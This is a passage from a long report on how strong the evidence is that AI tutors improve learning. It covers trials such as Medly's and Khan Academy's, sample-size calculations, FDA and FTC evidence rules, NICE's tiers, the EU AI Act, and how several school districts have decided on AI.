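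Khan Academy also announces a "six-percentage-point improvement", apparently by adding the 3.4 and the 2.7. Both changes tell the tutor more about a student's weaknesses, so their benefits may overlap, and the organisation would have to test them together to find out. Khan Academy adopts a change if the estimated chance that it is better exceeds 95 per cent and no other important measure gets worse. If 20 changes had no effect, about one would probably pass the 95 per cent test by luck.

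The Numi trial compared a product with and without its AI, and it shows that researchers can test the AI itself quickly. The software randomly assigned students to one version or the other as they logged in. Students practised during one class period in late March 2026 and took the test about a week later, and the paper came out in August. The trial was too short to show the effects of a year of use.

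### Medly's four-week trials

Medly is an AI tutor for GCSE science that sets practice questions and marks written answers against exam boards' criteria. Teachers tested it in their own biology, chemistry and physics classes through 39 short experiments, which the evaluators call micro-randomised trials. An online platform handled the random assignment and the analysis, so teachers did not need statistical training.

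Students first took a 30-minute test, and then the platform assigned each student to one of two groups. One group did one set activity on Medly each week for four weeks, which took about 30 minutes each time. The other group spent the same time revising the same topic with anything except Medly, including other revision software. This is a realistic comparison, because students who don't have Medly still revise.

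Of the 929 students who took the first test, 644 took the last. After adjustment for first-test scores, students with Medly averaged 13.95 marks out of 35 and the others averaged 11.39. The difference is 0.33 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.48.

The main weakness is that 33.2 per cent of the comparison group and 27.7 per cent of the Medly group were missing. If the extra students who stayed in the Medly group were all among its highest scorers, leaving them out would cut the estimate to roughly 0.17 SD. The true bias could be smaller or larger, since different kinds of students may have left each group.

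The evaluators wrote the test around the GCSE topics rather than using a standardised one. An AI system marked the answers and the students' own teachers checked the marks, but there was no independent marker blind to which students had used Medly. Medly also commissioned and paid for the evaluation. Dividing the effect by 1.7, as for other company-funded studies, gives about 0.19 SD. That is still promising for two hours of revision, but it concerns one topic shortly after students revised it, and provides little evidence about their eventual GCSE grades.

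The evaluators call the result preliminary and think the method's main advantage is that it is easy to repeat. A first trial gives an early indication, later ones check it with new versions and other schools, and the combined results show how much the effect varies. This only works if every trial is published and readers know which version each one tested. The evaluators recommend recording the version, but their own description of Medly does not name its models or give a version number.

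### Rolling out a new version by lottery

A company that introduces a new version gradually can measure its effect by randomly choosing who gets it first. Khan Academy's account of its redesign pilot includes praise from teachers and students but no comparison group. If Khan Academy had randomly chosen half of the schools in each pilot district to start a year early, the rollout would have been a randomised trial.

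Li and colleagues used this approach in their trial across 19 universities. Schools are often more willing to join such a trial because everyone gets the product eventually. However, the comparison ends when the last group starts using it. A district that makes half its classes wait until February can measure the effect of five months' use but not of a full year.

In some rollouts, a few more schools start each month. Evaluators then have to account for the date, or they will credit the tutor with progress that students make during the year anyway.

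### England's trials in 2027

The Education Endowment Foundation announced three randomised trials in November 2026, and plans to run them in spring and summer 2027:

| Students and subject | Comparison | Test | Schools sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 9 mathematics homework, for six weeks | Google Gemini's Guided Learning mode or the usual homework support | In class | Up to 51 |
| Year 10 science revision | Guided AI, standard AI (Microsoft Copilot or Gemini in both cases), or no AI | Without AI, one to two weeks later | Up to 63 |
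| Year 9 biology | With or without AI tools | Learning, and retention about three weeks later | Up to 20 |

The biology trial will also examine how well students judge when to hand a task to AI.

These trials will take longer to organise than a Medly trial or an A/B test, and Google or Microsoft may have changed the tools again before the results come out. But the science trial compares two ways of using AI with each other and with no AI. If guided use leads to more learning with both Copilot and Gemini, schools would have some reason to expect the same from the next version of either. A trial of one product used in one way would give them less evidence about later versions.

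### How many students a trial needs

Fast trials are useful only if they are large enough. Suppose the district wants to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. It will call a result statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and it wants an 80 per cent chance of getting a significant result if the true effect is 0.10 SD. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power. If it assigns students individually, the standard formula is:

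students in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.10² ≈ 1,570

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The 2 appears because both groups' averages are uncertain. Because the formula divides by the square of the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many students.

If the district assigns whole classes, it also needs the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With classes of 25 and a correlation of 0.15, the correction factor is 4.6, as in the invented trial. Each group then needs about 1,570 × 4.6 ≈ 7,200 students, or nearly 290 classes.

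Adjusting for students' earlier scores reduces this number, because it removes differences that existed before the trial. If earlier scores explain half of the variation in final scores, both within and between classes, each group needs about 3,600 students. The gain was larger in Tennessee, where the adjustment cut the standard error of the effect per term from 0.046 to 0.019 SD. Without it, the researchers would have needed almost six times as much data for the same precision.

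Even so, that trial was barely large enough. Its estimate for a school year had a standard error of 0.035 SD, which gives 80 per cent power to detect an effect of about 0.10 SD. If the true effect is 0.06 SD, a trial of that size would produce a significant result only about 40 per cent of the time. Medly's trials together could reliably detect only effects of about 0.21 SD or larger. Detecting an effect of 0.10 SD would take three or four more rounds of the same size, and Medly might change between rounds. The combined result would then average over several versions, which could suit a school that expects updates throughout its subscription.

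A pilot with 30 students in each group has only about a 7 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD. Without adjustment for earlier scores, its confidence interval extends about 0.5 SD either way. If the pilot finds no difference, the district can rule out a gain of 0.80 SD, but not a gain or loss of 0.30 SD.

Small pilots are better at exposing practical problems. If only three of the 30 students with the tutor ever use it, the district can be fairly sure that fewer than 30 per cent of similar students would use it under the same conditions. Rare faults are harder to rule out. If none of the 30 gets a seriously wrong explanation, the true rate among similar students could still be as high as about 10 per cent.

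### A protocol for a changing product

If the district with the invented tutor is planning a one-year trial, it should ask the company to keep version 3 unchanged until the state test in May, except for urgent fixes. If the company can't do this, perhaps because it relies on another company's model, it should provide a dated log of every change to the model, the instructions and the screen. EdReports found that companies often do not disclose which model they use, so the district may need to require disclosure in the contract.

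Before the trial starts, the district should also write down its main outcome and when the trial will end. A company that checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as they look good is more likely to mistake chance for a benefit. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5 per cent level, a product with no effect has about a 14 per cent chance of appearing to work or do harm at least once. The district could run the trial until May and stop early only if there are clear signs of harm.

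The comparison group should not get the tutor until after the test. If the district then adopts the tutor, some classes could wait longer so that the district can keep measuring the effect. If 16 of its 160 classes waited, the district could detect only a large effect, roughly 0.2 SD or more, even after adjusting for earlier scores. A company that did the same in 20 similar districts and combined the results could detect an effect of about 0.05 SD.

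After a routine change of model, it may be enough to rerun stored test cases and check the logs for changes in how students use the tutor, instead of running a new trial. The district should run a new comparison if the company changes when the tutor appears, whether it gives answers, or how much students have to do for themselves. The same applies if the logs show that students are asking for many more answers or have largely stopped using the tutor, even if the company describes the update as minor.

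## What proof medicine and advertising law require

A district that runs its own trial does work that some other buyers can leave to the seller. American law requires drug companies to prove that a drug works before selling it, and advertisers to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. England's health service has a graded scale of evidence for apps and other software. Nobody wrote these rules for AI tutors, but a deployer could copy parts of them into a contract.

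### Drugs sold on proof of safety alone

In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring companies to give the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains that an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. The law did not require proof that the drug worked. The agency sometimes asked for it anyway, for example when a deadly disease already had an effective treatment, because giving patients a worthless drug instead would be unsafe. (A tutor that replaces a good remedial lesson raises the same concern.)

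In 1962, Congress began requiring drug companies to prove effectiveness, after thalidomide, a sedative the FDA had not approved, caused thousands of severe birth defects around the world. The disaster was about safety, but Congress was already considering a broader drug bill, and the law it passed covered both safety and effectiveness. Companies now needed "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled" investigations by qualified experts. The FDA also had to approve each drug before it could be sold, whereas previously a company could sell a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days.

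Under the agency's regulations, an adequate and well-controlled study needs a clear aim, a planned analysis, a reliable measure of the outcome, and a way of assigning patients that limits bias, usually randomisation. It also needs a comparison, such as a placebo, another dose, no treatment or an existing treatment. Researchers can occasionally use records of earlier patients as the comparison, mainly when a disease is so predictable that any improvement would be obvious, but very little in education is that predictable.

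Because the law refers to "investigations" in the plural, the FDA long expected at least two convincing trials. Since 1997 it has been able to accept one trial with supporting evidence. Requiring a second trial makes it much harder for a useless product to pass by chance. A company that runs ten trials of such a product has a 22 per cent chance of at least one success, which could be enough for the top ESSA tier, but only about a 2.5 per cent chance of at least two. Drug companies also have to submit their unsuccessful trials.

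The 1962 law also applied to drugs already on sale, and the review that followed provides a rare measure of how many products work when sellers have to prove only safety. The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the drugs it had approved since 1938. Between 1966 and 1969, thirty panels of six experts examined about 3,400 formulations with 16,000 approved uses. They judged only 12 per cent of the drugs effective for every claim. The average drug had nearly five approved uses, and one weak claim was enough for it to fail. The failure rate for individual uses was lower, with the panels rating 40 per cent as less than effective.

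After more data, new trials and many legal disputes, the FDA concluded that about one-third of the drugs were ineffective. Formally, the FDA finds that such a drug lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness, so a few of them may have worked without anyone having shown it. Companies' confidence in the drugs they developed and doctors' years of experience prescribing them had not weeded out the ones that didn't work.

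Removing these drugs has taken decades. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a May 2026 decision on tablets that combine oestrogen and androgen, in a case with an original file number from 1976. Several cases are still open, and the agency lets companies keep selling those drugs until it decides. A district that buys a product before seeing proof should set a date when the contract ends if none has arrived.

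### Whether the 1962 law delayed useful drugs

Critics of the 1962 law argue that requiring this certainty made patients wait longer for new drugs. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) describes the best-known study, which the economist Sam Peltzman published in 1973. Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to model how many new drugs companies introduced each year, compared the model's predictions with what happened after the law, and concluded that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. The people who would have benefited from a drug that was never introduced are hard to count, because nobody can tell who they are.

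Defenders of the law can reply that a fall in the number of new drugs was partly the law's aim, since so many of the old ones did not work. Peltzman doubted that this explained much, arguing that the market had already punished companies that sold useless drugs. The FDA's review weakens that argument, because about 4,000 of the earlier drugs were still on sale when the law passed, and many turned out to be ineffective. But those drugs may have sold poorly, in which case removing them would have saved patients less than one would expect from how many there were.

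The 1962 law also ended the 60-day limit and gave the FDA more control over how companies tested drugs on people, so the fall in new drugs can't all be attributed to the requirement to prove effectiveness. Slow reviews caused some of the delay, and they have a different remedy. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for reviewers, on the condition that it met targets for its reviews. According to the FDA's history, the debate about delay then faded, although critics still hold their view.

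For a deployer, this history supports asking for proof of benefit and responding quickly once a company supplies it. A district that demands a trial and then takes two years to review the report adds to the harm caused by waiting without learning anything more.

### The reasonable-basis rule for advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for a factual claim before publishing it, but does not approve advertisements in advance. The reasonable basis rule dates from a 1972 case about Pfizer's advertising for a sunburn treatment. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test* notes that a company that makes a claim without prior evidence breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true.

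How much evidence is reasonable depends on six factors, which the FTC (1984) listed in a policy statement. They can be applied to the claim that the invented tutor raises mathematics scores:

| Factor | The tutor |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | A specific claim about cause and effect, which a parent or principal cannot easily check |
| Product | Software that children use for a whole school year |
| Consequences if the claim is false | Wasted money and lesson time, and perhaps less learning |
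| Benefits if the claim is true | Schools find a cheap way to improve mathematics |
| Cost of getting evidence | High for a year-long trial in many schools, lower if the company can randomise inside its own software |
| What experts consider reasonable | At least a fair comparison group and an independent test |

The cost of a trial is a reason to accept less evidence, while most of the other factors are reasons to require more. But if the company writes "studies show" or "tests prove", it must have at least the evidence those words imply.

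The FTC may consider studies that appear after an advertisement, for instance when deciding whether a case is worth bringing. But it does not let a company replace inadequate evidence with an entirely new study, and a favourable result later does not undo the original violation. A district could borrow this rule by asking the company for dated evidence that it already had when it published the brochure. If the only trial began afterwards, the company was guessing when it made the claim, even if the trial later supported it.

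*In Defense of the Pfizer Factors* (Beales, Muris and Pitofsky, 2012) argues for keeping this flexibility. All three authors had held senior posts at the FTC. They point out that regulators can mistakenly allow a false claim or ban a true one, and that the right amount of evidence depends on how much harm each mistake would do. They contrast this approach with the FDA's less flexible standard. Under a flexible rule, however, a company cannot be sure in advance how much evidence will be enough, and an optimistic company will probably settle on too little.

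For many health and performance claims, the FTC uses the more specific phrase "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Arnold & Porter's *FTC to Lumos* gives the usual definition, which covers tests, research and other expert evidence. Qualified people must have done the work objectively, using methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. Whether a randomised trial is required depends on the claim and on what experts in the field expect.

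### Pomegranate juice

POM Wonderful advertised its pomegranate juice and supplements as able to treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The company had sponsored dozens of studies, including several randomised trials.

POM had used its evidence selectively. According to the D.C. Circuit (2015), the federal appeals court that heard the case, POM repeatedly advertised a small study in which the juice appeared to improve patients' arteries, without mentioning the contrary results of two later, larger studies. In its study of erectile dysfunction, the advertised improvement came from a single unvalidated question, while the only validated measure showed no improvement. A company does much the same thing if it announces its AI tutor's effect on an in-house quiz but leaves out the state test results.

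The court agreed with the FTC that these claims needed at least one randomised trial, because POM had claimed that the juice caused the benefits and medical experts had testified that only such trials could establish causation. It accepted that trials can be expensive, but the FTC had observed that "the need for RCTs is driven by the claims" POM chose to make. A company with weaker evidence can make a weaker claim, as long as it discloses the limits of the research clearly enough for readers to notice. The tutor's maker could write, "Students who used the tutor more scored higher, but we have not tested whether the tutor was the reason."

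The FTC had also wanted POM to have two randomised trials before making any future claim about disease. The court reduced this to one, according to Justia's *POM Wonderful LLC v. FTC* (2015). Truth on the Market's *D.C. Circuit POM Wonderful Decision Begins to Rein in Excessive FTC Regulation* (2015) quotes the judges' concern that always demanding two trials could deny consumers "useful, truthful information" about products that work. American law protects truthful advertising as a form of speech, and the judges ruled that the FTC had not justified requiring two trials for every such claim, without deciding that one trial is always enough.

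A school district has more freedom. It is choosing what to buy, not restricting what a company may say, so it can ask for two trials.

POM's case concerned disease, and the experts were mostly doctors, so it doesn't establish that every claim about learning needs a randomised trial. Education researchers might accept a strong quasi-experiment for some of those claims. The FTC took its clearest position on learning claims in a settlement the following year.

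### Brain games

Lumosity is a subscription service with games meant to train memory, attention and problem solving. In 2016 its maker, Lumos Labs, settled FTC charges that it had deceived customers. The FTC alleged that the company claimed its 40 games would improve performance at school and work, delay mental decline in old age and reduce impairment from conditions such as stroke, and presented these benefits as scientifically proven.

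The FTC's *Stipulated Final Judgment and Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) sets different standards for different claims. Before the company bound by the order says that a product improves performance at school or work, it must have randomised, adequately controlled human tests, blinded as far as practicable and run by qualified researchers. The results must also hold up "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable scientific evidence", so one good result isn't enough if other studies contradict it. For most other benefits, including better performance of everyday tasks, the order requires competent and reliable scientific evidence but does not specify randomisation.

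A deployer could use the stricter paragraph almost unchanged. It covers the claim that most AI tutors make, and the allowance for blinding is sensible because students will always know whether they have a tutor. (Whoever marks their tests need not know.)

Brill (2016), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Julie Brill*, cautioned companies against implying that improvement within a game, a common kind of evidence, carries over to real life. Bastani and colleagues found the same problem with plain GPT-4, which raised students' practice scores but lowered their exam scores.

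The Lumosity order binds only Lumosity's maker, which settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court decided whether the FTC was right to insist on randomised trials. Another brain-training company, LearningRx, settled similar charges but defended its research in public. Kelley Drye's *It's Not Just In Your Head* reports that LearningRx cited randomised trials on cognitive skills and IQ, several quasi-experiments and test scores from thousands of clients, and called its decision to settle pragmatic. Even if those trials were sound, higher IQ scores would not show that the training treats autism or brain injury, two of the conditions the company allegedly targeted in its search advertising. A buyer should check that the trial measured the benefit the advertisement claims.

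### Cases about AI

The FTC applies the same rule to AI. In September 2024 it announced five cases under the name Operation AI Comply, and it has brought or settled others since.

The FTC case most relevant to schools involved Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The law firm Benesch reports that the company claimed 98 per cent accuracy, while the FTC put the figure at 53 per cent, little better than chance. Workado had sold the tool for general use but trained it almost entirely on academic writing, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado paid no penalty, but the final order, issued in August 2025, bars it from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence. The order also requires the company to keep that evidence, notify customers and report to the FTC each year for four years.

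In March 2026 the FTC settled with Air AI, which had sold AI services to entrepreneurs and small businesses. The FTC had accused it of false claims about earnings, refunds and product performance. CFO Dive reports a judgment of $18 million, of which the operators will pay $50,000 because they could not afford the rest. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 for deceiving customers about a marketing service called "Active Listening".

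These cases concern accuracy, earnings and what a service could do. None tested a claim that people learned more with AI, so the Lumosity case remains the closest guide. Enforcement also varies with the commission's leadership. Everything-PR's *Operation AI Comply* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool from the first group of cases, but later settled others.

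The payments are small compared with the harm alleged. Lumos Labs paid only $2 million of a $50 million judgment because of its finances, and the subscribers it had to notify were from a period that had ended about a year earlier. The FTC brought the Lumosity case under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, but in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that this section does not let the agency recover money for consumers. Its other ways of recovering money are slower or narrower. A school district cannot sue under the act, because only the FTC can enforce it. A refund clause in the district's contract would probably protect it better.

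### England's tiers for health software

The framework for digital products from NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, asks for stronger evidence as a product's function becomes riskier. NICE's *Section B* sorts products into three tiers:

| Tier | What the product does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saves money or staff time, with no direct effect on patients' health that anyone could measure | Electronic prescribing without advice about individual patients |
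| B | Helps people communicate, keep a health diary or get general advice | Messaging apps, mood diaries |
| C | Informs or guides decisions about a patient's care, diagnoses a condition or treats it | Software that reads brain scans after a stroke |

NICE's *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies* (2019, updated 2022) has 21 standards, 17 of which apply to every tier of product. These include showing that the claimed benefits occur in real use and agreeing with the buyer on how to track performance over time. Another three, on matters such as reliable health information and safeguarding, apply to tiers B and C. Only tier C products have to demonstrate clinical effectiveness. A product with functions in more than one tier is placed in the highest of those tiers.

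*The NICE Evidence Standards Framework for digital health and care technologies* (Unsworth, Dillon and colleagues, 2021) describes in more detail the kinds of study the framework called for before its 2022 update. For a product that diagnoses or treats, the minimum was a good experiment or quasi-experiment comparing it with current care, and best practice was a randomised trial in a setting relevant to the UK. A product that helped people change their habits or manage their own condition could meet the minimum with an observational study that included comparative data. Buyers could ask for the higher standard if the users were children or other vulnerable people, if a failure could do serious harm, or if the product would be very expensive.

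An AI symptom checker belongs in tier C. If it asks about a person's symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor or waiting at home, it is a triage system using individual health data, which NICE places under "drive clinical management". If it names a likely condition for the person to act on at once, it falls under "diagnose a condition". *Lessons for Vietnam on the Use of Digital Technologies*, a review that sorted products by NICE's scheme, put an AI self-diagnosis tool in that group. Either way, the maker must demonstrate effectiveness, and the trial by Bean and colleagues suggests testing the tool with real people typing the questions.

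A wellbeing app is harder to place. One with recorded mindfulness courses and sleep music fits tier B, because everyone gets the same material. An app that gives personal guidance on healthy habits falls in the lowest group of tier C, and one that offers therapy for diagnosed depression or insomnia falls in the highest. An AI chatbot adapts almost everything it writes to the user, so most AI wellbeing apps probably belong in tier C, even when the company describes them as general support. NICE bases the tier on the product's intended purpose, but partly addresses this problem by expecting the description of that purpose to take account of how people are likely to use the product.

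The framework is voluntary, and meeting it does not mean that NICE has approved the product. Some of these products also count as medical devices, and for those UK law requires clinical evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. *Considerations for regulation and evaluation of digital mental health technologies* notes that this evidence can come from published research on equivalent devices, so the law doesn't always require a new trial.

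Voluntary standards seem to have had a limited effect. *The Quality and Characteristics of Digital Mental Health Apps* examined the evidence presented for 436 apps in an assessment. About two-thirds offered evidence that users accepted the app or felt it helped, 13.5 per cent offered observational studies, and 27.1 per cent offered no evidence. A health service that relied on companies to volunteer good evidence would mostly receive surveys of user satisfaction.

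NICE also has a route for promising products that lack evidence. A buyer can use a subset of 16 standards, which leaves out clinical effectiveness for now, and agree on a plan to collect the missing evidence during early use. Education has no national equivalent, but a district could write a similar arrangement into a contract.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, classes a system as high-risk if schools use it to decide admissions, evaluate what students have learned, decide what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in exams. Evaluating learning includes using the results to steer a student's studies. An AI tutor that assesses students and chooses their next lessons could therefore be high-risk, although the act has exceptions for minor tasks. A chatbot that only answers questions about homework probably isn't high-risk.

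Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists some of the duties for high-risk systems, including managing risks, controlling data quality, keeping technical documentation and providing for human oversight. The systems must also be suitably accurate and secure. None of these duties requires proof that students benefit. Accuracy comes closest, but an AI tutor could mark every answer about fractions correctly without helping any student learn. Public schools will also have to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights, which again concerns harm.

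These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery. Companies that break the high-risk rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

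Some uses of AI are illegal whatever their benefits. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer students' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An AI tutor that uses a webcam to detect boredom would therefore be illegal even if the company proved that it raises test scores.

### Who must prove what, and when

| | Who needs the evidence | When | What it must establish | If the evidence is missing |
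|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | The company | Before sale, and the FDA must agree | The drug is safe and has the claimed effect | The company cannot sell the drug |
| US advertising law | The advertiser | Before the claim appears, though the FTC usually checks only afterwards | The claim has a reasonable basis | An order to stop, and sometimes a payment |
| NICE's framework | The company, if a buyer asks | Before purchase and during use | A benefit, with proof suited to the tier | The buyer can refuse |
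| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in education | The company, with some duties for schools | Before sale, from December 2027 | Control of risks, and suitable accuracy | Fines, or removal from the market |

Drug law offers the most protection because someone other than the seller reviews the evidence before the drug can be sold, but it depends on a large expert agency, which schools do not have. The advertising rule costs much less to run and covers nearly every product, but a false claim can bring in customers for years before the FTC acts, if it acts at all. NICE's framework leaves the buyer to check the evidence, and the buyer has good reason to do so but may not know how to read a trial.

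The maker of the hypothetical tutor could sell version 3 to an American school district without showing proof of benefit to any regulator. If its brochure says that the tutor raises mathematics scores, the company should already have good evidence for the claim, but the district will have to ask to see it.

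## How much proof to require before deployment

American school districts mostly decide for themselves how much evidence to require before buying an AI tool, and their decisions vary widely. In 2025 Miami-Dade, the country's third-largest district, began giving Google's chatbot Gemini to more than 105,000 high school students. In September 2026 the two largest, New York City and Los Angeles, stopped most of their students from using generative AI at school. None of the three seems to have relied on a study of whether the tools help students learn.

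### What the three districts relied on

In *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), the New York City Mayor's Office announced a one-year moratorium on student-facing generative AI from preschool to eighth grade, which affects nearly 600,000 students. The mayor argued that children need teachers and human connection, but the announcement cites no study of learning as a reason for the moratorium. He promised to spend the year studying the technology's effects.

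New York City high schools can run five pilots with at most 50,000 students in total. The city chose the pilot tools for their safety and privacy standards, for keeping teachers in charge, and for leaving the thinking to students. These criteria are sensible, but a tool could meet all of them without teaching students anything. Students may use Edia, a mathematics coach in the pilots, for up to 20 minutes a week, or about 12 hours a year. That is close to the 10.8 hours of practice associated with a gain of 0.08 SD in Tennessee. Detecting a gain that small takes thousands of students and a comparison group. New York has enough students, but the mayor's office did not mention a comparison group. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, a coalition that had campaigned for a full moratorium also complained that the policy lacked metrics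 for evaluating tools.

Los Angeles went further, and did so less formally. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reports that administrators acted on their own authority to block generative AI for all students on district devices, in the spirit of a June school board vote to limit screen time. Board members learned of the block at a committee meeting. A spokesperson told K-12 Dive, a trade news site, that the restrictions would stay in place while the district reviewed how AI is used in teaching and what safeguards it needs.

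The earlier screen-time measure did cite research. Washington Examiner's *Los Angeles schools take the lead in issuing classroom screen time limits* describes findings that children aged 8 to 11 with high screen time had lower cognitive scores and a higher risk of obesity. This correlation can't establish that screens caused the differences, and it is even weaker evidence about how 20 minutes of AI mathematics practice affects a sixteen-year-old.

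Miami-Dade tested extensively before its rollout, but the tests were about safety. WLRN's *How Miami schools are leading 100,000 students into the AI future* (2025) reports that staff spent months comparing nearly a dozen tools for accuracy, privacy and fairness, and posed as teenagers to provoke racist or violent replies. The case for a benefit rested mainly on jobs. A board member argued that AI would affect everyone's work, and a principal said that teenagers were already using chatbots and needed guidance. The article also quotes RAND, a research organisation, which thought it unlikely that generative AI was measurably improving teaching and learning.

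Valle (2025) wrote in *Miami-Dade County Public Schools uses Gemini for Education*, a post on Google's blog, that Gemini works "like a personal tutor" and lets students deepen their understanding. Miami-Dade could have tested this claim by choosing at random which high schools got Gemini a year early, then comparing their SAT results with those of the other high schools. The SAT is a national college admissions test that neither Google nor the district wrote.

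A school district needs evidence about test scores when it claims that AI will help or harm students' learning. It can reasonably allow AI to prepare students for work, or restrict AI to protect their privacy, without that evidence.

### Independent proof before wide use

Fairplay, a child advocacy group in Boston, wants schools to stop using generative AI with students until somebody proves that it is safe and teaches effectively. Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) calls for a five-year pause. Guidance from Fairplay (2025) said that the research should be independent. A strict version of this position would require a randomised trial.

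Students have little say over what their school buys, and a company has much less reason to pay for a trial after the sale. When American drug companies had to prove only safety, about a third of the drugs they sold turned out to lack good evidence that they worked. Most classroom software has had small effects, so a new product is more likely to have a small effect than a large one. Withdrawing a technology can also be slow. Leonie Haimson, who co-chairs a parents' group on student privacy, told Fortune (2026) that it had taken more than ten years to ban phones from schools.

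Researchers need schools to run trials in, so if every school waits for proof, nobody can produce it. Fairplay could answer that a pause on ordinary use can exempt small, registered trials with parents' consent, and that would work. But this exemption undermines the case for a fixed five-year pause, because one product might pass its trial in the first year, while another could change several times before anyone was allowed to buy it.

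A pause also doesn't restrict the use of AI with the weakest evidence of benefit. Los Angeles has no policy yet on students' own devices, so a student there can still have a chatbot write an essay at home but can't use a supervised AI tutor in class. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports a related objection from supporters of AI education in New York, who said schools are the best place to learn to use the technology because teachers can provide support and safeguards.

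### Proof scaled to the stakes

NICE's tiers and the FTC's factors both require more evidence where a mistake would do more harm. Under the same approach, a school would require little evidence for a program that makes vocabulary quizzes and much more for one that replaces a reading teacher.

Florida has adopted a partial version. WLRN's *Florida approves statewide AI rules for K-12 schools and colleges* (2026) reports the state board's vote in September, and the Florida Department of Education's *Internet Safety Policy* contains the text. Districts must give tools extra review if children in fifth grade or below will use them, and may not deploy AI designed to simulate friendship. They must also review whether each tool improves student outcomes, but the absence of studies "may not, by itself, preclude approval". This wording appears to stop a district from requiring a trial before it buys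 a tool, even one that takes over a large part of the school day.

To scale proof to the stakes, buyers need to know how people will use the product, and they often guess wrong. Bronson describes an Arizona district that bought a mathematics tool for students who needed extra help, but teachers now use it mostly in ordinary lessons for everyone. A company can exploit the same uncertainty by calling its tutor an optional supplement when it expects schools to build lessons around it. The best remedy is for buyers to check the usage logs after a few months and require more evidence if the tool has become more important than planned.

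### Release, measure and improve

Sal Khan told Barshay he does not regret releasing Khanmigo before knowing whether it was effective. He is confident that the release did "no harm", because Khan Academy worked hard to protect students' data, keep conversations safe, prevent cheating and reduce mathematical errors. He added that the early release had let the organisation learn and, he hopes, build a more helpful version.

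The part about learning is persuasive. The tutor's main weakness was that students did not want to talk to it, and a laboratory study that required them to use it would have missed this. Khan Academy also let outside researchers study the logs, praised a trial with an unflattering finding about its AI, and redesigned the product.

"No harm" is harder to defend. The safeguards Khan listed concern privacy, safety and accuracy, and a tutor could do well on all three while students learned less than they would have without it. The Tennessee trial makes it unlikely that the whole program did worse than ordinary remedial sessions, but it did not isolate the tutor's effect, so it can't rule out that the AI itself did some harm. The best evidence that Khanmigo did little harm is that most students hardly used it.

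Khan could reply that a small, reversible risk was worth taking to find out what students would do with an AI tutor. It probably was, but Khan Academy could have found out sooner whether students learned from the tutor. The Tennessee results came out about three years after the release. Releasing a product early provides evidence of benefit only if some people go without it for comparison. If Khan Academy had chosen the first schools by lottery, it might have had a first answer within about a year.

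### Letting users decide

Utah's state board of education has adopted Gemini, but local agencies have "full discretion" over whether to use it, according to Molly Hart, the state superintendent, in Utah Policy's *USBE adopts Gemini for Education to enhance student learning and teacher support*. By the same reasoning, teachers, parents and students could also be given the choice.

There are good reasons for this view. The effects of AI on learning vary so much between studies that an average from elsewhere may be a poor guide to one classroom, and the teacher there knows things that no researcher does. The case is even stronger for adults. An accountant can stop using an AI assistant at any time, so it would be unreasonable to require a randomised trial before she tries one.

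People observe how things went with a tool, but its benefit depends on how things would have gone without it. Accelerate quotes a teacher in Newark who began the year sceptical of AI and then saw "tremendous growth" in students' reading while they used Quill, a literacy program. Students usually read better in June than in September, so even if the growth was real, Quill may not have caused it. Both the Turkish students and METR's developers misjudged what AI had done for them.

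Better information and real choice would both help. Florida's rule requires parents to opt in before a child uses an AI tool directly, and schools to offer a comparable alternative without AI. This protects families who object, but it gives the others no evidence about whether the tool works. Users' judgment is good enough when they can see the result for themselves, as with a translated letter or a tidier spreadsheet, but it is a poor basis for claims about learning.

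### Whether effect sizes should decide

The National Education Policy Center's *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education* reprints a post by Ben Williamson, the Edinburgh researcher who commented on the retracted ChatGPT review. Williamson argues that most research on AI in education narrowly compares test scores with and without a technology, and that others then quickly combine the results into meta-analyses. He thinks poor studies have so contaminated this literature that nobody should base policy on it. He cites an audit by Patrick O'Neill in which none of the meta-analyses examined provided a valid basis for its claims.

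Williamson expects technology companies to supply the missing evidence. Google is running randomised trials of its tutors in Sierra Leone and the UK, and OpenAI has built a set of measures for Study Mode, its version of ChatGPT for learning. If academic research has lost its credibility, schools may come to trust the companies' results instead.

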